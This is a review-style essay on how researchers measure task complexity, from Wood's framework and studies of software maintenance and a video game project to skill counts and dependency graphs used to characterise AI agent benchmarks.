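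### All three dimensions in business software

*In Search of Software Maintenance Productivity and Quality* (Banker and Slaughter, 1994) set out to measure dynamic complexity as well as component and coordinative complexity, defining all three for software on the basis of Wood's framework. Banker and Slaughter wanted to know how far a program's complexity explained the effort of maintaining it. They cite figures showing that companies at the time often spent 80% to 95% of their information systems budgets on maintaining existing software.

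Software suits Wood's framework well. Someone who changes a payroll program, for example, has to understand its data items and instructions, how its parts depend on each other, and how the order they run in can change. An analyst can look for all of this in the program's text, which is a much fuller record than most kinds of work leave.

Banker and Slaughter studied a national retail chain whose software was written in COBOL, a programming language common in business. They collected data on maintenance projects completed over two years and on thirty months of errors in 5,000 program modules. In their preliminary results, complexity strongly affected both maintenance effort and reliability, after allowing for the project teams' skill and experience.

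The later article, *Software Development Practices, Software Complexity, and Software Maintenance Performance* (Banker, Davis and Slaughter, 1998), covers 29 projects to enhance existing software and 23 applications at the retailer. Its two-stage model first relates how programmers developed the software to how complex it became, then relates that complexity to the effort of enhancing it later.

Applications built with a code generator, which writes code automatically, tended to be more complex and to take more effort to enhance. This surprised the retailer's managers, who had expected the tool to save effort. Packaged software, which a company buys ready-made, tended to be less complex and to take less effort to enhance.

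These results suggest that a measure based on Wood's dimensions can help explain costs that matter to a business. But 29 projects at one company is a small sample for separating the effects of three dimensions that are probably correlated. The developers may also have used the code generator mostly for applications that would have been complicated anyway.

A program's complexity is also distinct from the complexity of a task that someone performs on it. Correcting a payslip heading and rewriting the tax rules may both involve the same payroll program, but they require very different acts. In Hackman's terms, a measure of the program describes the task's materials, not the behaviour it requires. Such a measure can still predict maintenance costs on average, because programmers usually have to understand some of the surrounding program before they can safely change part of it.

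### How rarely anyone measures all three

*Task Complexity: Extending a Core Concept* (Hærem, Pentland and Miller, 2015) reviewed more than 700 studies that cited Wood or Campbell. According to *Towards a dynamic theory of enacted complexity* (Goh and Pentland, 2018), only one of them, by Banker and colleagues, measured all three of Wood's dimensions.

The figure of one in 700 makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it was, because many researchers cite Wood for a definition or as background without trying to measure complexity. A fairer comparison would include only the studies that measured at least one dimension.

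Goh and Pentland report that researchers most commonly counted only the required acts, which makes intuitive sense and is convenient. Researchers were doing this long before they had AI agents to evaluate. For a task with twenty acts, an analyst has to list twenty things to count the acts, but has to consider 190 pairs to find the dependencies between them. To measure change, someone has to repeat both analyses while the work goes on.

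Counting only acts would do little harm if tasks with more acts always had proportionally more dependencies and more change. In Figliè and colleagues' three tasks, it would have given the same ranking as the full score. But those tasks were designed to become more complex in every respect except change, and in ordinary work a task with more acts doesn't necessarily have more dependencies.

### Counting paths instead of acts

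Hærem and colleagues also proposed representing a task as a network showing who does what and what they do next, and measuring complexity by the number of paths through it. They kept Wood's acts, cues and products as the elements of a task. Conventional measures describe a task separately from the people doing it, which is reasonable when an experimenter gives one person a fixed task, but less so when several people work out what needs doing as they go along.

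In an invented example, an expense claim goes through three steps: opening, checking and payment. Ana and Ben can each do any step and can pass the claim to each other at any point. "Ana checks the claim" and "Ben checks the claim" are separate acts in the network, so it has six acts. In one path, Ana opens the claim, Ben checks it and Ana pays it. With two choices at each step, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths.

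The number of paths soon grows much faster than the number of acts:

| Steps | People who can do each step | Acts in the network | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 1,024 |

Going from five steps to ten doubles the number of acts but multiplies the number of paths by 32. Hærem and colleagues argue that complexity also grows exponentially, whereas Wood and Campbell assumed that it grows in proportion to the required acts. The measure also fits the familiar observation that adding people to a software project can make it more complex. If a third person joins Ana and Ben, Wood's list of required acts stays the same, but the number of paths rises from 8 to 27.

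The number of paths grows rapidly only if Ana has alternatives. If she does everything in a fixed order, there is only one path, whether the job has three steps or a hundred, but Wood's coordinative score still rises with every step.

When the order of steps doesn't matter, a task can have a high path count because it needs very little coordination. The clerk's four unrelated errands, from watering the plants to posting a letter, have a coordinative score of zero but can be done in 24 orders. An observer who saw clerks use every order would record many paths.

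A path count seems to measure the variety of ways people do a task rather than how demanding the task is. Extra paths can make work harder or easier, as in Campbell's model, and an exponential count magnifies the problem.

The count also includes paths that nobody has taken. Pentland and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers derive the possible paths from the relations they have observed between actions. If Ana once passed an opened claim to Ben for checking, and Ben once passed a different, checked claim to Ana for payment, the network contains a path that joins the two handovers, even if no claim ever followed it.

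This can hide a real dependency. Suppose the company doesn't allow whoever opened a claim to pay it, and an observer records four claims:

| Claim | Opens | Checks | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ana | Ben |
| 2 | Ben | Ana | Ana |
| 3 | Ana | Ben | Ben |
| 4 | Ben | Ben | Ana |

All four claims follow the rule, but together they include every possible handover from opening to checking and from checking to payment. The network therefore still has eight paths, four of which break the rule. The rule makes the work harder to organise because Ana and Ben have to remember who opened each claim, but it doesn't change the path count because the network records only which act directly follows which.

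### A video game project over 15 months

Goh and Pentland applied path counting to a project at an American video game studio, where a team of 8 to 15 people was making a mobile game meant to teach teenagers how to handle peer pressure, especially over drugs. Goh observed the project for 15 months, attending team meetings, client meetings and play tests and interviewing team members.

The team updated its task schedule daily. Goh and Pentland compared 122 versions of the schedule, from May 2011 to February 2012, to see which tasks the team had added, removed or worked on. They kept the 2,428 tasks that had both a start and an end date. They classified each task by activity and role, using six types of activity, such as building, revision and testing, and four roles, such as art and design. This gave 24 possible combinations, such as "art building" and "design testing", each of which could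 be an act in the network.

The team worked in three-week periods called sprints. For each sprint, software drew a network showing which acts followed which and used it to calculate an index of enacted complexity. Goh and Pentland use this term for the complexity of the work as people carry it out. Each one-point increase in the index means roughly ten times as many paths through the network.

The index rose from 2.68 in the third sprint to about 4.7 in the fourth, fell to 1.56 in the fifth, reached 5.80 in the eighth and then declined to 1.80 by the eleventh. The increase from the fifth sprint to the eighth corresponds to about 17,000 times as many paths. A count of acts could not have varied this much, because there were never more than 24 kinds of act to count.

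Goh and Pentland used the interviews and meeting notes to explain these changes. The programmers and artists had started building before the designer had worked out how the game should play. When the design changed, they had to revise finished work, and tasks began to move back and forth between departments. Some artists spent only five hours on pieces that needed ten because they expected the team to throw many of the pieces away.

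As deadlines approached, the team postponed tasks and dropped features, and the index fell from 5.80 to 3.16 within one sprint. But simplifying the game created new work. For instance, the programmers had built a combat system for three mice against three enemies, and had no time to adapt the code properly when the team reduced this to one against one. Later, the head of the studio saw the half-finished game and pushed for major changes to improve it. Goh and Pentland conclude that the team alternated between making its work more and less complex, and that outside pressures alone can't explain these shifts.

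Goh and Pentland's study provides much richer evidence about change than an experiment with fixed data. But it follows only one project, so it can't show how often such swings occur or whether they caused the delays. Goh and Pentland say there is no basis yet for judging whether the same index values would be worrying elsewhere.

The index also depends heavily on choices the researchers made:

- The length of the period matters a great deal. The index for the whole project is 18.1, more than 12 points above the highest value for any sprint. On a scale where each point means ten times as many paths, that is a factor of over a trillion.
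- The categories matter too. Goh and Pentland began with twelve types of activity and merged them into six. With twelve, the network could have had twice as many acts and a very different number of paths.
- The method puts tasks in a single sequence, although the team did some of them at the same time. Goh and Pentland think that this probably understates complexity where simultaneous tasks depended on one another.

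In *From actions to paths to patterning*, a later article on the same project, Goh and Pentland (2019) present the paths mainly as a way to study why patterns of work become more or less varied. They also point out that adding acts or handovers tends to increase the number of paths mathematically. The rise in complexity when the team added work is therefore not a discovery in itself, but we can learn from the project why the team kept adding and removing work.

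"Variety" seems a better name than "complexity" for what the paths measure, but one number may not be enough to describe it. *The effect of repertoire, routinization and enacted complexity* introduces two further measures: the number of recognisable patterns in a routine and the share of observed actions that fit them. A team with many patterns that cover nearly all of its actions may know several good ways to do the job, while a team whose actions fit few patterns may be improvising.

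### Complexity as described and as enacted

Goh and Pentland contrast enacted complexity with "descriptive" measures, such as Wood's, which use an idealised account of the task. Both can be useful for the same piece of work, and Hærem and colleagues suggest comparing the idealised task with what people are observed to do. If a studio plans for each piece of work to go once from design to art to programming, but the work actually goes back and forth a dozen times, the difference shows how far the project has departed from its plan.

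However, enacted complexity has a serious drawback for comparing performers. If two studios made the same game, one in an orderly way and the other by redoing most of its work twice, the disorganised studio would probably have far more paths and so would appear to have completed a more complex task. The same could happen if researchers calculated complexity from the trajectory of an AI agent that wandered through a task.

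Measuring complexity from a task's description avoids rewarding disorganisation, but it can leave out work that the task requires. Some of the mouse game's revisions were avoidable, but others came from trying ideas that nobody could have judged in advance. No analyst could have listed all the required acts at the start, because the designer hadn't yet decided what the game would be.

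## Counting skills from benchmark descriptions

Task descriptions are the easiest evidence to collect about what a benchmark's tasks demand, because researchers can read them without running an agent or timing a person. Wang and colleagues had a language model choose the skills for each task from a fixed list, which made it practical to score thousands of tasks. But the resulting skill count depends heavily on which skills the list includes.

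### A list of 41 work activities

The list comes from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. O\*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* defines work activities as general types of behaviour that occur in many jobs. Wang and colleagues arranged these activities in three layers. The broadest has four categories: information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others. These divide into nine narrower categories and then into 41 activities, such as "Getting Information" and "Scheduling Work and Activities".

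O\*NET also has lists of "skills", but these mostly name capacities that help a person learn, such as "active learning", and rarely refer to concrete work. Wang and colleagues therefore took their data from the work activities instead, and used "skill" as people who build agents do, to mean a kind of workflow that an agent must be good at.

Hackman's distinctions also support this choice. O\*NET classes work activities as job-oriented, so they are close to what he called behaviour requirements. Active learning is closer to an ability requirement, which also describes the performer.

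### How many skills benchmark tasks need

Wang and colleagues included only benchmarks that let the agent act in an interactive environment and had at least some tasks resembling real work. Labelling all 72,342 tasks in the 43 benchmarks would have been expensive and repetitive, because some benchmarks contain thousands of very similar tasks. They therefore drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until further batches added little new information, which left 10,288 tasks. They then gave GPT-5 each task's description and the list of activities, and asked it to identify every activity the task involved. GPT-5 found at least one valid skill for 95.5% of the tasks.

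27.0% of tasks needed one skill and 32.6% needed four or more, so the typical task needed two or three.

These percentages describe the sample, which differs from the full set of tasks. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop together contain 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the sample. In ColBench, an agent works with a simulated partner on programming and design; in WorkArena, it uses business software; and in WebShop, it uses an imitation online shop. The sampling rule is a sensible way to find out which skills a benchmark covers, but it gives the smaller benchmarks much more influence over the figures for a typical task. ColBench, which Wang and colleagues name as an example of low complexity, makes up 28% of all the tasks but 8% of the sample, so the share of single-skill tasks would probably be higher if every task counted equally.

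They also found that many benchmarks with automatically generated tasks, including ColBench, scored lower than benchmarks with human-written tasks. Their examples of human-written benchmarks were GDPval, a set of assignments from many occupations, and TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company. They concluded that generated tasks often capture only simplified fragments of real work, and recommended basing such tasks on realistic combinations of skills.

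This comparison doesn't show that automatic generation causes the lower scores, because the benchmarks also differ in subject, and a longer description gives the model more activities to find. Longer texts also tended to get higher complexity scores in Doleh and colleagues' scenarios. A fairer test would have people and a program write tasks on the same subjects and at the same length.

A benchmark can also cover many skills overall while each task requires only a few. ColBench's sampled tasks together cover 20 of the 41 skills, fewer than GDPval (24) and TheAgentCompany (23) but more than any other benchmark in the study. Even so, an agent may rarely have to combine several of them in one task. The number of skills per task matters more to an employer who wants to hand over whole assignments.

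### Two checks of the labels

Wang and colleagues report two sets of agreement figures, for the skill labels and for labels that placed each task in an occupational domain:

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 90 tasks from across the benchmarks | 20 tasks from each benchmark |
| Annotators | Two | Three graduate students from the researchers' institution |
| Agreement on domains | 90.9% | 92% |
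| Agreement on skills | 89.3% | 93% |

The main text refers to the appendix for details, but these were probably separate checks, because the samples and annotators differ. The appendix's check is more informative because it includes every benchmark and nearly 850 tasks, allowing for two benchmarks with fewer than 20 tasks. The main text's sample has only about two tasks per benchmark. With 90 tasks, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the difference between 89.3% and 93% may be chance.

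In the appendix's check, the annotators graded the model's labels instead of choosing their own. People who see a plausible answer tend to accept it, so independent labelling might have produced lower agreement. The annotators judged whether the labels captured the core intent of the task. That is a reasonable standard for deciding what kind of work a task involves, but a skill count has to include every skill, even the minor ones.

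Even a small rate of missed labels would distort the higher counts. If a task needs four skills and the model has a 90% chance of finding each one independently, it will find all four 66% of the time. A task that needs one skill would get the right count 90% of the time, provided the model adds no extra labels. Unnecessary labels would raise the counts. The annotators' rubric separated missing labels from extra ones, so publishing the rate of each would show whether the counts are more often too low or too high.

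Most of the disagreements involved ColBench and GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Wang and colleagues attribute this to vague descriptions such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media work or to computing. The labels are therefore least certain for these two benchmarks, one of which is their main example of a low-scoring generated benchmark.

### One task with scores of 4, 2 and 1

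Suppose an agent receives some expense claims and the company's travel policy, along with this invented description: "Check the claims against the policy, total the allowed amount for each employee, decide which disputed claims to pay, and draw up a payment timetable." One reasonable labelling is:

| Part of the task | Activity (41) | Narrower category (9) | Broad category (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
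| Check the claims | Evaluating Information to Determine Compliance with Standards | Information and Data Processing | Mental Processes |
| Total the amounts | Processing Information | Information and Data Processing | Mental Processes |
| Decide which to pay | Making Decisions and Solving Problems | Reasoning and Decision Making | Mental Processes |
| Draw up a timetable | Scheduling Work and Activities | Reasoning and Decision Making | Mental Processes |
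| **Skill count** | **4** | **2** | **1** |

The task needs four skills, two or one, depending on the layer.

The choice of layer can also change how tasks compare. Another agent has to look up a train time, decide whether to take that train, tell a colleague and record the trip in a log. These are much smaller jobs, but they fall into four different broad categories, so the task scores 4 on every layer. It is therefore as complex as the expense claims on the layer of 41 activities, but four times as complex on the layer of four categories.

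Wang and colleagues count skills in the layer of 41, which makes finer distinctions than their other layers but is still broad. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) explain in *Future of Work with AI Agents* that O\*NET has three levels of work activity: generalized, intermediate and detailed. The 41 skills, such as "Getting Information", are generalized activities. Preparing a budget and typing up someone's notes are both detailed activities under "Documenting/Recording Information", so a task that required both would count as needing one skill, although most people would regard them as very different work.

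The published figures for each benchmark's coverage of the list may mix layers. Nearly all of them correspond to a whole number of skills out of 41. The exceptions are 44.4% for TravelPlanner, 33.3% for DeepPlanning and 22.2% for BEHAVIOR-1K, which correspond to four, three and two of the nine categories in the middle layer. The researchers seem to have used that layer for these three benchmarks. If so, these three figures aren't comparable with the other forty.

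Labels on the same layer can also overlap. O\*NET's definition of "Processing Information" includes auditing and verifying, so someone could count checking the claims and totalling them as that one activity, which would give the task a score of 3.

### Who decides which activities count?

Shao and colleagues also labelled tasks with O\*NET's generalized activities, but they used the database's existing links between tasks and activities. They surveyed 1,500 workers about 844 computer tasks, such as analysing credit data and financial statements to judge the risk of a loan. They chose complex tasks with several steps, yet the published table of activities adds up to only 958 labels, or about 1.1 per task.

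By contrast, about 70% of the benchmark tasks that Wang and colleagues sampled got two or more labels. Part of the gap arises because the two sets of tasks differ and Shao and colleagues left out several activities. The labelling method probably also contributes, because Wang and colleagues asked a model for every relevant activity, which encourages a longer list than O\*NET's links do. A task that scores 3 with the model's labels may therefore involve the same amount of work as one that scores 1 with O\*NET's links.

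Shao and colleagues left out the activity "Working with Computers" because their study was already limited to work that digital agents might do. Wang and colleagues kept it, and it was one of the two most common activities in their benchmarks, along with "Getting Information". An agent that edits a spreadsheet is always working with a computer. Adding this label to every such task raises all their scores by one, which doesn't help distinguish the tasks by complexity. If the model adds the label only when the description mentions software, the score depends on how the description is worded.

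### Does the number of skills measure complexity?

In Wood's terms, a skill count is closest to component complexity, but it leaves out much of what his index includes. Two of the invented tasks from the discussion of his formulas show the difference. The clerk's spending check needs about three skills, because pulling the claims and looking up the limit are both "Getting Information". Copying twelve facts into the personnel form needs one, "Documenting/Recording Information". The skill count therefore ranks the check as more complex, but the form has the higher component score, 12 against 6, because Wood counts cues.

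Using the same skill repeatedly does not raise the skill count. Finding the year a company began trading takes one skill, and so does finding the company's founder, then the founder's birthplace, and then the mayor of that town when the founder was born. Wood's index would count each of these lookups, because they are distinct acts with different cues. The skill count also omits the order of the lookups, which matters because finding the birthplace requires knowing the founder.

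We also can't treat the skill count as a minimum number of acts, because one act can have two labels. Shao and colleagues mention that O\*NET links a financial manager's task of approving or rejecting loans, or coordinating those decisions, to both making decisions and guiding subordinates. A manager who rejects a loan may have performed only one act.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't capture every dimension of procedural complexity and call it "a proxy for the breadth of capabilities involved". Breadth is useful to know because an agent that can't communicate with a colleague will fail any task that depends on doing so, however well it handles spreadsheets. A benchmark with many skills per task is more likely to reveal such a gap than one that repeats the same skill. But a long task that repeats one skill tests whether the agent can keep going without a mistake, which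 the skill count doesn't measure.

The number of skills is therefore better described as a task's breadth than as its complexity. Breadth may rise with complexity in many benchmarks, but skill counts alone can't show how closely the two are related.

### Packages, plans and yes-or-no questions

Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) tried a different way of assessing complexity from descriptions. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* presents their system, AgentSkillOS, which helps agents find and combine skill packages. A skill package is a folder of instructions, scripts and other material that an agent can load when needed. They profile the complexity of their 30 test tasks by the number of packages each requires, the number of files it must produce and the number of file formats.

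del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, review studies of how AI affects work, and ask four yes-or-no questions about the task in each study. Does it need specialised knowledge? Is its goal ambiguous? Do its parts depend critically on one another? Does it need extensive resources or context? A task with at least three yeses is complex, and any other task is simple.

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey ways of evaluating agents and describe "goal complexity" using three criteria they credit to Chiappetta and Mahari: whether the agent must break the goal into subtasks at different levels of abstraction, how many steps its plan needs, and whether it must satisfy several objectives at once.

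These measures correspond to Wood's model only in part:

| Measure | Closest part of Wood's model |
|---|---|
| Distinct skills | Component complexity, but only kinds of act |
| Required skill packages | Component complexity |
| Output files and formats | Products, which Wood doesn't score |
| Specialised knowledge | None; it concerns the performer |
| Ambiguous goal | None; it is closer to Campbell's model |
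| Interdependent parts | Coordinative complexity |
| Resources and context | Component complexity, through cues |
| Breaking a goal into subtasks | Component complexity, and coordinative if the subtasks depend on one another |
| Plan length | Component complexity |
| Several objectives | None; Campbell's multiple end states |

Counting skill packages, unlike using O\*NET labels, doesn't require anyone to infer a task's requirements from its finished description, because the experts who wrote the AgentSkillOS tasks chose the packages first and designed each task around one or more of them. But packages have no standard size. Many independent developers write them, and more than 280,000 were public by February 2026. The same presentation with charts would need one package if a developer put charts and slides together, but two if they were separate.

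Output files are easier to count, but their number is a poor measure of the acts needed to produce them. One task from Li and colleagues asks for a calculus lesson made up of an animation and a handout, two files in different formats that require quite different work. A request for twelve monthly invoices would produce six times as many files, but an agent could make them all with one short script. Counting formats works better here, since the lesson scores 2 and the invoices score 1.

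Plan length is closer to Wood's acts than any other measure in the table, because each step is something to do. Lassiter and Bent define it as the estimated number of steps an AI system needs, compared with the number a person would take on a similar task. If the comparison is a ratio, a four-step task and a forty-step task both score 1 whenever the AI and the person need the same number of steps. The ratio would describe how efficient the AI system is, and the number of steps alone would be a better measure of the task.

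The interdependence question in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues is the most direct measure of Wood's coordinative complexity in the table. The answer is yes if a task has several components and the failure of any one would ruin the whole. This takes into account how serious a dependency is, which Wood's count of links doesn't, but it doesn't show how many critical dependencies a task has. The answer also isn't always obvious. The review answers no for programming a simple web server, although a server that can't read requests is useless even if it can send replies.

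The rule of three yeses loses most of this information. A long calculation may depend on every step being right, but if it has a clear goal, simple arithmetic and a few figures to start from, it gets only one yes and counts as simple. Drafting contracts and other legal documents gets two, for knowledge and context, and also counts as simple. Management consulting and business strategy for small firms both get yeses for ambiguity and interdependence, but consulting gets its third for specialised knowledge and business strategy for context. The two-way split is adequate for the review's purpose of seeing whether AI helps people differently on simple and complex work, but a scale for comparing agents would need to keep the four answers separate.

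Lassiter and Bent also reproduce a five-level scale of goal complexity from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), which combines parts and dependencies. At level 1, an agent pursues a single goal directly, and at level 2 it needs a more complex sequence of actions. By level 4 it must balance and sequence many subgoals. The scale pairs these levels with complexity classes from computer science, which describe how fast the computing time for a type of problem grows with the problem's size. Levels 1 and 2 share a class, so the classes can't be used to distinguish them. The classes are also of little use for judging a single task of fixed size. Sorting a million names belongs to an easier class than timetabling in general, but a timetable for three people may take only a minute to make by hand.

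Much of the dependency structure in an agent's plan can come from the planning strategy rather than the task description. AgentSkillOS has a language model draw a graph for each task, with a node for each skill package and an arrow wherever one package needs another's output. Counting the arrows would give something like Wood's coordinative score. But when Li and colleagues had the model plan the same 30 tasks from identical descriptions using three strategies, the graphs differed. The model added preparation and refinement stages when told to put quality first, and produced the largest and deepest graphs, with the most arrows. It produced the smallest graphs when told to put simplicity first.

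The simplest plans are the best candidates for measuring the task itself, because the model had to leave out every node the task didn't need. The remaining nodes are close to what Wood calls required acts. Before using these plans as a measure, someone would have to check that each one is minimal and that different models drew the same arrows between nodes.

None of these measures counts changes in a task's demands while the work is under way. Lassiter and Bent discuss disruptions, but as part of the agent's resilience rather than the complexity of its goal. One of their metrics is the share of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from early errors or ambiguities without help. An agent could score well because it recovers skilfully or because its tasks seldom went badly wrong, and we would need a separate measure of the disruptions to know which.

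## Why a task description reveals parts better than dependencies or change

Wang and colleagues set coordinative and dynamic complexity aside, saying both are "difficult to estimate reliably from benchmark task descriptions". They report no test of this claim, and it applies only to their skill counts, which they inferred from the descriptions. They took steps from trajectories, so thin descriptions can't explain why they counted the steps without looking for dependencies among them. Convenience may be part of the reason, as Goh and Pentland suggest it was for researchers studying people at work. Still, the claim about descriptions is plausible, and there is a good argument for it.

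### Goals, discretion and surprises

Most descriptions give a goal and leave the performer to work out the activities. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe a task with about fourteen steps in nine words: "The goal is to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm". An experienced programmer could guess many of those steps. But a link joins two steps, so a reader has to infer both to find it. If a reader correctly infers each step 90% of the time, independently, they will have both steps of a given link only 81% of the time, and must still judge whether the link exists.

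Even careful designers sometimes leave requirements out of a task description. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 48 office and software tasks for *MAC-Bench*, which tests how well teams of AI agents work together. When they reviewed the tasks, they found one in which a budget summary counted towards the score but was missing from the list of required outputs.

When a task description lets the performer choose the method, many of the dependencies between steps come from that choice. Someone told to serve cake can buy one or bake one. If they bake it, they must mix the ingredients before baking them and let the cake cool before icing it. If they buy it, they must pay before leaving the shop. The only dependency common to both methods is that they must have a cake before serving it. A recipe specifies most of the method, so it makes many more of the dependencies part of the task.

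The problem is worse when a task is new, as the mouse game was at the start. Nobody has settled on a usual way of doing a new task, so an analyst can't fill the gaps in the description from experience.

Change is even harder to find in a description, because it usually comes from the environment. The employee's message about a new spending limit reaches the clerk halfway through the job, after the manager has given the instruction. A reader who knows about expenses can infer that the clerk must total the claims before comparing them with the limit, but not that the limit will change on Tuesday afternoon. A benchmark designer who wants to test how an agent handles a surprise also has a good reason to leave it out of the description.

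These points don't all support the claim equally. Discretion makes both the number of acts and the number of links uncertain, since baking a cake takes more acts than buying one. Missing activities also affect both counts, though they affect links more. Only the point about change sharply distinguishes between what a knowledgeable reader can and can't infer from a description.

### Five lookups and a chain of five

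Suppose one agent has to find the years in which five companies began trading. Another has to find which company makes a certain printer, who founded that company, where the founder was born, who is now mayor of that town, and which party the mayor belongs to. Both tasks have five steps. The first task has no links between steps, while the second has four, because each of its later steps needs the answer from the one before.

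Assume that each agent has a 95% chance of getting a step right when it has the correct starting information, and that an error in the chain spoils everything after it:

| | Five separate lookups | Chain of five |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5 | 5 |
| Links | 0 | 4 |
| Chance that all five answers are right | 77% | 77% |
| Expected number of right answers | 4.75 | 4.30 |

The chance of getting all five answers right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, in both cases. The expected number of right answers is 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 for the separate lookups, but 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵ ≈ 4.3 for the chain, because each answer in the chain is right only if all the earlier ones are. The difference grows with the number of steps. With twenty steps, both agents would complete the task 36% of the time, but the separate lookups would produce 19 right answers on average and the chain about 12.

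If a benchmark gives credit only for complete success, the two tasks look equally demanding, and step count predicts the score as well as any other measure. Dependencies between steps matter when someone gives partial credit, repairs a mistake or divides the work. Correcting one wrong trading year means redoing one lookup, but correcting the founder's name means redoing that step and the three after it. Five agents could do the separate lookups at the same time, but if they split the chain, four would have to wait for earlier steps.

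A description can still reveal the whole chain. The question "Which party does the mayor of the town where the founder of this printer's maker was born belong to?" is awkward, but its grammar shows all four links. A vaguer request, such as "Find out about the politics of the printer founder's home town", leaves the reader to guess how many steps there are and how they fit together.

### Finding links in written procedures

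Step counts are also partly inferred from text. To check their complexity levels, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to compare pairs of task descriptions from adjacent levels, and the model picked the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. If a description is enough to estimate how many steps a task has, it may also give some indication of their order. The open question is how much less accurately readers judge dependencies than parts.

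Instructions that spell out a procedure offer the best chance of finding links. Shirai, Kameko and Mori (2023), in *Towards Flow Graph Prediction of Open-Domain Procedural Texts*, studied 120 articles from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides, on subjects such as making soap and fixing a bicycle chain. An annotator marked the elements in each article, including actions, materials and tools, and then drew labelled links between them. A second annotator repeated the work for a tenth of the articles. The two agreed on 90% of the elements but only 57% of the links. (These figures are F1 scores, which fall both when an annotator misses an item and when an annotator adds an extra one.)

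Some of that gap arises because annotators who disagree about an element will also disagree about its links. As a rough estimate, if they agreed on each end of a link 90% of the time, independently, they would agree on both ends about 81% of the time. Actual agreement was much lower, at 57%, so the links themselves were harder to agree on. However, many of these links connect an action to its material or tool, as in "cook" and "onion", rather than put two acts in order. Agreement on Wood's precedence relations alone could be higher or lower.

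Studies of laboratory instructions also found lower agreement on links than on parts. In *An Annotated Corpus for Machine Reading of Instructions in Wet Lab Protocols* (2018), agreement between annotators was about 0.76 on actions and other elements and between 0.61 and 0.66 on the relations among them, where 1 is perfect. The researchers compared relations only where the annotators had marked matching elements, so disagreements about the elements can't explain the difference. But they looked only at relations within a single step, not at the order of steps.

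Links between steps can be harder to identify. The four students who annotated laboratory protocols for *Process-Level Representation of Scientific Protocols with Interactive Annotation* (2021) agreed least when the same item played a part in more than one action. The researchers suggest this is because such links usually cross sentences. Even so, the students' complete graphs matched well, with an F1 score of 85%. This is encouraging for measuring coordinative complexity, although the score combines elements and links.

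Language models show a similar pattern. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement*, had models turn written procedures into graphs and then correct them. Their system, text2flow, simulates paths through each graph to find dead ends, and compares the graph's logic with the original wording. With GPT-4o as the model, it achieved these F1 scores against reference graphs:

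| What the system had to find | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Actions | 0.78 |
| Links showing which element follows which | 0.48 |
| Links that apply only under a condition | 0.36 |
| Links from a constraint to the action it restricts | 0.71 |

A link counted as correct only if its type and both ends were correct. If each end were right 78% of the time, independently, both would be right 61% of the time. On that rough estimate, more than half of the fall from 0.78 to 0.48 comes from having to find two elements instead of one. An analyst who starts with only the text still faces this obstacle, but one with a reliable list of steps would avoid much of it.

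The score of 0.71 for constraints also shows that links aren't always much harder to find than actions. A constraint often appears right beside the action it restricts, as in "pay the claim only with a valid receipt", but the order of two actions may depend on a remark several sentences earlier. The distance between two elements in the text may matter as much as whether the analyst is looking for elements or links.

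These scores have risen quickly. An earlier method based on GPT-3 scored 0.64 for actions and 0.20 for sequence links on the same collection of procedures, so the score for actions has risen by about a fifth and the score for links has more than doubled. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found a gap of around 15% between how well GPT-4 plans sequences and how well it plans graphs. Both GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, so current ones may well do better. Links are difficult to estimate reliably with the available methods, but that could change.

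A graph can match the text and still leave out part of the task. In *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs*, Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of turning a recipe for corn casserole into a plan. The recipe gives a baking temperature but doesn't mention preheating the oven. When a language model added that step, the researchers classed it as a hallucination, though many cooks would call it part of the job. Even a recipe leaves some steps for the reader to fill in, so an analyst who wants to know what the task requires has to decide which unstated steps to include.

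Garg and colleagues also check that each step in a graph takes its inputs only from the steps it is listed as depending on, and that those steps produce what it needs. These checks would catch a comparison that uses employee totals before any step has produced them. They might miss an unneeded rule that the clerk must look up the limit before pulling the claims, because a graph with that extra link could still pass both.

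### What the rest of the task package adds

Besides the task description, benchmark designers usually have a reference solution, scoring code and the files or software that make up the environment. An analyst can use all of these without running an agent. Figliè and colleagues could count the links in their factory tasks because they had the finished scripts.

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, compared how well different parts of the package predict an agent's success. They used 45,769 tasks that required an agent to fix a problem in a software project, and trained a statistical model to predict whether at least one of the agent's attempts would succeed. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one, so guessing would give 0.5.

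| Information given to the statistical model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Features of the description | 0.60 |
| Features of the software project | 0.84 |
| Features of the reference solution | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.86 |

The description added almost nothing once the model had the other two. This is weaker support than it seems for the claim that descriptions leave out most of what matters, because the description's features were linguistic, such as sentence structure and ambiguous pronouns, and none measured what the agent was supposed to fix. A programmer who read the same description for its content might predict success much better.

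The study also measured difficulty for only one agent. The most informative features of the solution were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate edits and the distance between them. These features describe how much the agent must change and how scattered the changes are, but not whether one edit depends on another. The study is therefore good evidence that the package contains useful information missing from the description's wording, but only weak evidence about dependencies.

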